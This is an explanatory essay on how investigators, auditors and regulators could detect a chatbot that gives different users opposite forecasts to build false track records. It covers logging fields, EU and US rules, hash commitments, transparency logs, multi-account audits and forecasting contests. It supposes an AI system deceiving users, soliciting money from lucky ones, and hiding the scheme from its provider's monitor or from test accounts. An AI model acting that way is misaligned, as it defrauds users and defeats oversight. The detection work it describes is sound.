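A monitor can compare only the forecasts that someone has recorded. Companies that log their AI systems usually have much of the necessary data already. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors as the usual contents of a log. Such a log would show that Ana and Ben received different forecasts, but it might not show why, or whether either forecast came true.

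### A sample record

The table shows an invented record of one forecast. Each entry is there because a test for a false track record depends on it.

| Field | Ana's record | What an investigator couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | Whether Ben's answer differed only because it came from another version |
| Time of the answer | Monday 2 November 2026, 09:14 | Whether the forecast came before the event, and whether news broke between Ana's question and Ben's |
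| Standing instructions | No. 118 | Whether an operator arranged the split |
| Memory supplied to the instance | "Last five forecasts for this user: all correct" | Whether a winning streak changes how the chatbot treats a user |
| User's stated view | Expects a cut | Whether the chatbot was just agreeing with her |
| Sources retrieved | The bank's October minutes and one news report | Whether different search results explain the different answers |
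| Event and deadline | The central bank cuts its main rate on 5 November | Which other forecasts to compare with this one |
| Answer and confidence | "It will cut. I'd put it at 95%." (95%) | How far users' forecasts differed, and how accurate they were |
| Request to the user | None | Whether the chatbot asks lucky users for money or account access |
| User key | U-4471 | Which users have seen only successes |
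| Outcome, added 5 November | Cut | Whether the forecast was right |

Suppose Ben's record matches Ana's, except that his forecast is 55% and his conversation ran under instructions No. 119. The investigator should start by reading the two sets of instructions. If the instructions are the same but Ben's memory entry shows two recent failures, the investigator should next replay his question with Ana's memory entry. If only the forecasts differ, repeating the question many times will show whether ordinary variation could explain the difference.

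The log should preserve the memory text exactly as the instance received it, because the stored version may change after every conversation. Standing instructions can run to many pages, but the provider can store each version once and log only its number. The provider should also keep the model itself available, because nobody can replay a question on a version that no longer exists.

The wording of the answer matters as much as the percentage, because a hedge may contain no percentage. And if a model extracted "95%" from a sentence that said "up to 95%", an analyst can correct the mistake only by reading the sentence.

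The user key links one person's sessions without naming them. The provider can produce it by combining the account number with a secret number in a one-way formula. The same account always gets the same key, but an outsider can't work back from the key to the account. Changing the secret every month would protect users better, but it would break up their histories. A run of ten weekly forecasts would be split into three or four pieces, none with more than five forecasts.

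The outcome should be logged in a separate, dated entry, with the original forecast left unchanged. Otherwise a dishonest operator could rewrite the forecast after the event, unless the log is tamper-evident (later changes can be detected).

### Why the log has to include people who left

Providers often delete data when someone closes an account. This protects privacy, but it can create survivorship bias in the log because users who left are missing from it.

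A split-prediction scheme that starts with 1,024 people and runs for five events sends 1,984 predictions, and exactly half of them, 992, come true. If the provider deletes the records of everyone who left after a wrong prediction, only 32 people's records remain, and all 160 predictions in them are correct.

The deletions also remove the conflicting answers. All 32 survivors received the correct prediction each time, so the forecasts they received have zero variance. An analyst who pooled what was left would find a consistent forecaster with a perfect record.

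Even a moderate difference in how often people delete their data can distort the measured accuracy. Suppose 1,000 users received a correct forecast and 1,000 a wrong one. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second delete their accounts, the log will contain 980 correct forecasts and 800 wrong ones, so the chatbot will appear to be 55% accurate instead of 50%.

One solution is to add each departing user's results to an anonymous tally before deleting their records. For the scheme above, the tally would show 512 people whose first prediction was wrong, 256 with one success and then a failure, 128 with two successes and then a failure, and so on. The provider would also need to keep a running count of how many people heard each forecast for each event. Together, these would preserve the evidence of the split without keeping anything else about the people who left. Someone in a very small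 group could still be identifiable, so the provider might have to merge such groups.

### What the law covers

As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table below appears to require anyone to compare what an AI system told different users about the same event. Only some of them cover ordinary chatbot conversations.

| Rule | Applies from | Is an ordinary chatbot conversation covered? |
|---|---|---|
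| EU AI Act, automatic logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The rules cover the model, but don't require a record of each conversation |
| California, incident reports | 1 January 2026 | Only if it is part of a critical safety incident |
| New York, incident reports | 1 January 2027 | Only if it is part of a critical safety incident |
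| US and EU records of financial advice | Already in force | Only if a regulated financial firm is using the chatbot with clients |

### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing as examples of high-risk purposes. The Act's list of high-risk purposes doesn't include forecasting interest rates or football results.

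A general chatbot might still be covered, because people can use it to screen job applicants. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing suggested otherwise. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. If the Commission keeps this proposal, the logging rules could apply to many ordinary chatbots. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version.

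The rules don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes on the Act's list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, with some exceptions for public authorities.

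Even a covered chatbot might not have to keep the record shown above. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the data that produced a match. The article doesn't mention forecasts, confidence or a key that links one user's sessions.

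The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide suggests using logs of a system's individual outputs to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's behaviour. Drift detection looks at many outputs together, but it could easily miss a split-prediction scheme, because the overall share of "yes" answers stays the same if half the users are told "yes" and half "no" every month.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Under the Act, a company that sells an app under its own name can itself be a "provider", even if another company runs the model. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same six-month minimum for "deployers", the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system in their work.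 Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use, so a provider could write those instructions to include comparing customers' forecasts, though Article 26 does not require it to.

A six-month log is long enough to catch a scheme based on weekly football matches. But many central banks decide on interest rates only eight times a year, so the log would cover about four decisions, and a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four right. The problem is worse for events that take longer to resolve. If a chatbot predicts in January 2027 who will win the US presidential election in November 2028, a provider that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum could delete the forecast 16 months before the result.

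### Bans and orders to keep data

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to every AI system, including ordinary chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned purposefully deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An operator that used a split-prediction scheme to sell worthless investment advice might well break this ban. But the ban doesn't require anyone to keep logs, so proving a breach could be difficult.

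The 2026 amendment lets the European Commission's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers systems whose model and application come from the same company, such as ChatGPT or Claude's app. National authorities would generally handle a tips company's app that runs on another company's model. A retention order can't recover conversations the provider has already deleted, so someone would have to become suspicious before the deletion.

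ChatGPT also has duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU designated it on 31 August 2026 and gave it four months to comply with rules on assessing and reducing risks (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). But the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses (Stan, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, 2026). Whether it covers a forecast might therefore depend on whether the chatbot searched the web first.

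### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 53 requires technical documentation about a model's training and testing. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, including assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Neither article requires a record of what the model told each user.

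Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess, and its definition includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through deception or personalised targeting. A large split-prediction scheme fits that definition quite well, so a provider following the code would have good reason to test for one, but it could choose a method that examines conversations one at a time.

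The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Providers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team with access to only one product's logs might need wider access to find conflicting forecasts, and it could cite this rule when asking for it.

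### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's amendments, signed in March 2026, brought its law closer to California's. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risk, as Davis Polk notes.

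A false track record would rarely count as a critical safety incident under California law. The definition includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deceiving users isn't enough, so a model that also hid a split-prediction scheme from its provider's monitor would come closer to qualifying, but the scheme would still have to materially increase catastrophic risk.

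California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers an AI system that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft by false pretences if a person did it. But the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot with a million users that charged the 977 luckiest $500 each would take about $490,000, roughly 0.05% of the $1 billion threshold.

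In New York, according to IRMI, an incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It needn't include the relevant conversations, which an investigator would want and the developer may have.

### Advice from brokers and investment advisers

Financial firms have to keep much more. The SEC's Rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep written communications about the advice they give, generally for five years. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. In the EU, the MiFID II investment rules require firms to keep electronic communications about client transactions for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

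These rules have no general exception for messages written by an AI model. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. If Ana asks her broker's chatbot which shares to buy, the broker will probably have to keep the answer. If she asks a general chatbot the same question, its provider usually has no such duty, because it isn't a registered adviser or broker. The rules also don't cover a betting-tips app, because a tip on a horse isn't investment advice.

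What a firm must keep can also depend on whether it is an adviser or a broker. A message that only forecasts a central bank rate cut might not count as advice under the adviser's rule, but the broker's rule is broad enough that a broker would probably have to keep it. Neither rule clearly requires a firm to keep the memory text that led its chatbot to write a message. An SEC examiner could use the saved messages to find that clients had received opposite forecasts, but might be unable to find out why.

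Brokers must also supervise their communications with customers, and advisers must have procedures designed to prevent violations. A careful firm might respond by comparing its chatbot's answers across conversations. It could also review a sample of conversations individually, but that would probably miss coordination between them.

### Limits on keeping conversations

By contrast, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and shouldn't collect more than it needs. People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions that include data it must keep by law. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for log retention. A provider whose chatbot isn't high-risk has no such baseline, so it would need its own justification for keeping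 forecasts for six months.

The GDPR still applies to logs that identify users by key instead of name if the provider can match the keys to accounts. Users' questions can also reveal information about their health, which the GDPR gives extra protection. For example, someone who asks whether a drug trial will succeed may have the illness the drug is meant to treat.

No-retention contracts further limit the AI Act's six-month rule. The rule applies only to logs under a company's control, so under such a contract the operator may have the only copy. This arrangement is reasonable for a hospital protecting its patients, but it would also suit a dishonest tips company, which would then hold the only evidence.

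Courts can override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

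The case shows that a provider can preserve deleted conversations when it has to, but a court order is a poor substitute for a planned log. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, and that the order didn't affect customers with no-retention agreements. A random sample of 20 million conversations, like the samples in Anthropic's pilot, might reveal opposite answers about a popular event but would seldom show one user's winning streak.

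### Keeping the forecast and deleting the rest

A provider could reduce this conflict by extracting each forecast and deleting the conversation around it. Ana's record would keep her forecast, its confidence and the fields needed to compare it with Ben's, but not her mortgage payments or what she had said about her divorce. The memory entry could also be shortened to "five correct, none wrong".

The main disadvantage is that nobody could correct extraction errors later. In the study by Joko and colleagues, one method found almost three times as many claims as another in the same conversations, so a provider that used the stricter method might permanently lose many forecasts. It would help to keep the sentence that contains each forecast, and a small random sample of full conversations from users who agree.

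Replays would also be harder, because a fresh instance would need the original context. The provider could keep full conversations for a few weeks and replay any that look suspicious, preferably before the event. It could then reduce all the conversations to forecast records.

The provider could then start the retention period for each forecast record when the result is known, instead of when the chatbot gives its answer. A football prediction might stay in the log for a few months and an election forecast for two years. To follow a run of ten interest-rate decisions, the provider would have to keep the first record for more than a year after its result. It would have to explain why it needed the data for that long, but keeping a few lines about a forecast should be easier to justify than keeping a whole conversation.

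Once the run is over, the provider could destroy the secret number used to generate the user keys. An analyst could still see that one person had received ten correct forecasts, but could no longer calculate which account the key came from. An unusual combination of questions might still identify the person, so the provider should eventually replace the individual records with tallies.

None of this would help if a contract forbade the provider from keeping even the forecasts. The provider could change its standard contract to require operators selling predictions to accept a forecast log, while hospitals and law firms keep their stricter terms. A dishonest operator might then describe its service as something else, but if the contract allowed it, the provider could check for forecasts during conversations.

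## Checks that do not depend on the provider

A provider may keep a complete forecast log but never examine it, or refuse to share it. Outsiders can still run their own checks, but these will expose a false track record only if they include the forecasts that failed.

### Sealed predictions

*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* describes a stockbroker, Alice, who wants to convince an investor, Bob, that she can pick winning shares. If she tells him this month's picks, he can buy them without paying her. If she shows him last month's, he can't be sure she didn't change them afterwards.

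Alice can solve this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically recover the text from its fingerprint. Alice publishes the fingerprint before the month starts and the picks after it ends, and Bob checks that they match. She should add a long random string to her text before hashing it. Otherwise, if the prediction were just "yes" or "no", Bob could hash both words and see which matched.

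George's *Sealed Predictions* quotes an example from January 2011, when a member of the forum LessWrong posted the fingerprint of a prediction that they weren't ready to discuss. The method depends on a strong hash function to produce the fingerprint. In Cryptopals' programming exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, someone publishes a fingerprint that supposedly covers the scores of all 2,430 baseball games in a season. If the hash function is weak, they can wait for the real scores and then forge a document that contains them and matches the fingerprint.

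Even a strong function doesn't stop a forecaster from sealing every possible prediction. Ten yes/no events have 1,024 possible sequences of results. The forecaster can write out all of them, publish the 1,024 fingerprints under different names, and reveal only the sequence that comes true. Its fingerprint is genuine and dates from before the events. This is easier than the postal scheme because nobody reads the 1,023 wrong predictions. In *Predic-tweet*, shabda makes the same objection to fingerprints posted on Twitter and proposes a tool that would hold people to revealing what they had sealed.

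Readers therefore need one complete, public list of fingerprints from each forecaster, so that they can count as wrong any prediction that the forecaster never revealed.

Making sure that each forecaster has only one list is harder. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents forecast events from the betting site Polymarket. The agents seal their forecasts on a public blockchain and reveal them after the deadline. According to the paper, this gives each agent a record that nobody can falsify or report selectively. But anyone can register another agent by generating a new pair of cryptographic keys. The contest limits each agent to one submission per round, which doesn't prevent one person from running 1,024 agents.

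Longer records make extra identities less useful. If 1,024 agents each predict a different sequence of ten yes-or-no results, one of them will get every result right. If they guess 350 results by coin toss, the luckiest will get about 59% right. That could still impress a reader who didn't know about the other agents, so a contest should also require an identity that is expensive to replace, such as a registered company. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 forecasts to detect a small advantage over market prices. They have so far published only simulated results.

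### How the web catches two versions of one record

A forecaster could also keep two lists and show each to different people. In computer security this is called equivocation, and web browsers already rely on a system designed to make it detectable.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site. A false certificate can help an attacker impersonate the bank. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record their certificates in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) mentions Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates turned up in the logs.

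Each log is append-only, which means that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without leaving evidence. It is built as a Merkle tree, a structure made of hashes of hashes. This is how it would look with four forecasts in place of certificates:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| Root | k, the hash of g and h together |
| Middle | g, the hash of a and b together; h, the hash of c and d together |
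| Bottom | a, b, c and d, the hashes of forecasts 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, sets out two proofs that anyone can then ask for.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Someone who holds forecast 3 needs only d and g from the operator. They hash the forecast to get c, combine c with d to get h, and combine g with h. If the result is k, the forecast is in the list exactly as they have it. For a list of a million forecasts, they would need about 20 hashes.

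A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the earlier entries. Suppose the old root is k, and the operator adds forecasts 5 and 6, whose combined hash is i. The new root is the hash of k and i, so an observer who kept k needs only i to check the new root. If the operator had deleted or reworded one of the first four forecasts, hashing k and i would not produce the new root.

Neither proof rules out a second tree. An operator could put "the bank will cut" in the tree it shows Ana and "the bank will hold" in the one it shows Ben, and both trees would pass every test. Because of this weakness, Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. But the two trees have different roots, so if Ana and Ben compare the signed roots they received for lists of the same length, the operator's signatures prove that it kept two versions.

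Most users will never meet, so somebody has to compare the roots for them. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) assigns this to independent "witnesses" and shows that they can both prevent an operator from maintaining two versions and detect it afterwards.

An operator could also leave a certificate out of every version. To make this detectable, the log issues a signed receipt when it accepts a certificate, which commits the operator to including it, typically within 24 hours. Chrome users who opt in send a random selection of these receipts to Google, which checks that the certificates appear. Treitz used software to search a model of the system for attacks and found that the basic system works only if the log operators are honest. Sending receipts to an auditor removes that condition, but comparing roots doesn't. However, the receipts reveal some of the websites a person has visited.

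### A public log for AI forecasts

A log of every forecast a chatbot gave would list opposite forecasts together. To hide them, a dishonest operator would have to omit some forecasts or keep two logs, and the checks used for certificates could detect either.

| Certificate Transparency | Equivalent for AI forecasts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate in a fixed format | A forecast with an event, a deadline and a probability | Chat answers often lack one or more of these |
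| An authority that logs its certificates | A provider or operator that logs its forecasts | A strong reason to take part |
| A browser that rejects certificates without receipts | An app that warns users about forecasts without receipts | Somebody to build it and make it standard |
| A website owner who recognises a false certificate | A reader who notices two opposite forecasts | Public access to the forecasts |

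The third row may matter most. Certificate authorities log their certificates because the main browsers reject unlogged ones. A tips company that stayed out of a forecast log would lose nothing unless app stores or customers required it to take part.

The fourth row is difficult because conversations are private. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that public logs are unsuitable for chatbot conversations, which contain personal information and which users can delete, edit or continue in several directions. It proposes a private alternative that combines the hashes of all of a user's conversations into one root, which the user and the company both sign. The user's own devices then compare the roots they receive. In a test with 21 KB of text, the scheme added only 0.9% to the storage needed.

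Ana could use such a system to prove what the chatbot told her, even if the company later denied it. The system wouldn't reveal a split prediction by itself, because Ana and Ben would each have a valid record of their own conversation. But they could both send their signed forecasts to a consumer group, which could compare them without trusting screenshots.

A provider could protect privacy better by publishing a single official forecast for each event, such as a 70% chance of a rate cut, and updating it as news came in. An independent app could then compare each user's answer with the official figure. Ana's 95% and Ben's 55% would both fail the check, and neither conversation would have to leave the user's phone. This would work for direct questions, but less well for advice that only implies a forecast.

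A log also records only a model's output. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining AI and cryptography, recording a model's answer on a blockchain does little to establish that the answer is trustworthy. Readers would still have to score the forecasts.

### Asking from many accounts

Outsiders who can't get the provider's logs can ask a chatbot the same question from many accounts. If it gives one answer to half its users and a different answer to the rest, ten accounts will all get the same answer only about once in 512 attempts. If only 5% of users get the second answer, an auditor needs 59 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

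The auditor should ask the same question several times from each account, to see whether answers differ more between accounts than within one. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, used a similar comparison to test whether ChatGPT's website gave the same health advice as OpenAI's API, the connection software developers use. They collected 600 answers by putting 50 patients' questions to each of two models, three times through each route. For the model that searched the web, two answers from the same route shared about 17% to 18% of the pages they cited. Answers from different routes shared 10.9%, so the route made a difference beyond chance. The medical content differed much less.

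Auditors often prefer the API because it is faster, and testing the consumer product can be hard. Pu and colleagues also tried to test ChatGPT Health, a mode for medical questions, and got another 126 answers, but it switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions. The other eight were about someone else's health.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* describes an audit of seven chatbot systems that used 11 new accounts and asked every question five times. The researchers turned off memory, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and sent matching questions to the website and the API within seconds of each other. The chatbots scored 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites than through the API and were slightly less consistent. The researchers couldn't rule out that companies were secretly sending some accounts to different versions of a model.

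New accounts with memory turned off are useful for finding conflicting answers, but they can't show how a chatbot treats someone who has seen a run of correct predictions. That takes accounts that stay active for weeks. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) shows that researchers can run many such accounts at once. They planned 1,120 and, after some failed verification, ran 826 for an average of about 12 days each. If that many accounts received five predictions, each split evenly between two outcomes, about 26 would see only correct ones. The auditor could compare these with the other 800 to check whether the chatbot asked only the lucky accounts for money.

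Companies can interfere with this kind of audit. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used five automated accounts per location for the European elections, but search engines blocked some of them. A dishonest company could interfere more subtly by giving suspected test accounts its most careful answers. Terms of service may also forbid automated accounts. The audit of seven chatbot systems sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection.

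Recruiting real users, as Wang and colleagues did for ChatGPT and Gemini, avoids some of these problems. However, their study used only 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys. Auditors could recruit a new group for each event, but to study winning streaks they would have to keep the same people for weeks.

### Checking that everyone gets the same model

Two users may get different forecasts because the company has given them different models. An auditor can investigate this without the company's help, because models differ in how often they give particular answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses these differences to identify models from one-word answers to prompts such as a request for a random number. An auditor could collect many such answers from two accounts and compare how often each number came up. The paper also cites an earlier audit of services claiming to run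 Meta's Llama models, which found that a third of the services differed from the published versions.

A service might switch models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that uses the text of the answers. The auditor runs the genuine model separately and calculates how likely it is to produce each answer. The test has to allow for harmless differences, such as hidden instructions or a different randomness setting. It also requires a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use the test on ChatGPT or Claude.

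*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Test questions should therefore look like ordinary ones.

Passing such a test would not clear an operator, which can split its customers through its instructions alone.

### Donated transcripts

Users can also give researchers their past conversations. In the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. The files record when each message was written and which model answered, so an analyst could tell whether two conflicting forecasts came from the same model on the same day.

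Three hundred donated histories may contain very few forecasts of the same event. If one donor in 100 had asked about the central bank's decision, there would be three answers to compare, and a chatbot that split its predictions evenly between two outcomes would have a 25% chance of giving all three people the same prediction. Donations would work better for a small betting app whose customers all receive tips on the same matches.

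The donors may also be unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 people shared their conversations from the companion app Character.AI. People who had used chatbots for longer were more likely to donate. They are also more likely to be surviving users, so their transcripts could make a chatbot look more accurate than it is. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found less of a difference. The researchers asked 767 people who had already shared their ChatGPT histories for their records from a survey website. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't agree. But all 767 had already donated once, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from people who would never donate.

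Two transcripts can be enough to prove that a company gave opposite tips, so an investigator looking for contradictions doesn't need a representative sample. Estimating how many customers were misled requires a representative sample that includes former customers.

Donors also risk being identified. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected complete histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and removed names and contact details on each donor's device before upload. The researchers still decided not to publish the conversations, because several years of life events can identify a person without a name. For a study of split predictions, donors could send only the forecasts and their dates.

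### Public forecasting contests

A public contest avoids the privacy problem by publicly asking every system the same questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a contest with 1,000 regularly updated questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. Its organisers publish both the forecasts and the scores. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the data up to August 2026, the files contain 423,396 forecasts from 572 entries on resolved questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites.

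Entrants can't submit only the forecasts they like, because a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. The organisers fill any gaps with a forecast of 50%, which is fair because entrants choose what to skip before they know the results. The same rule would be far too generous if entrants sealed their forecasts and chose which to reveal after the results were known. A guesser could seal a forecast of 0% or 100% on each question, reveal only the correct half and let the organisers fill in the rest. The guesser's average Brier score would be 0.125, better than the 0.25 earned by honestly forecasting 50% every time.

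Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems in this contest were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, had objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters still led on those questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8. The July result answered that part of its objection. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the newer questions.

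Entrants can submit several systems, and some are anonymous. If a company could enter 20 versions anonymously and later put its name to the best one, it would be acting like a fund company that incubates funds in private. The public files would still contain the other 19, but readers might not know whose they were.

A good score also applies only to the system that earned it. Cassi AI's entry breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A chatbot that uses one of those models may do none of this when Ana asks about interest rates, and her opinion or past conversations may influence its answer. An auditor could ask the chatbot the contest's questions from ordinary accounts on the day the forecasts are due, then compare its answers with the published forecasts.
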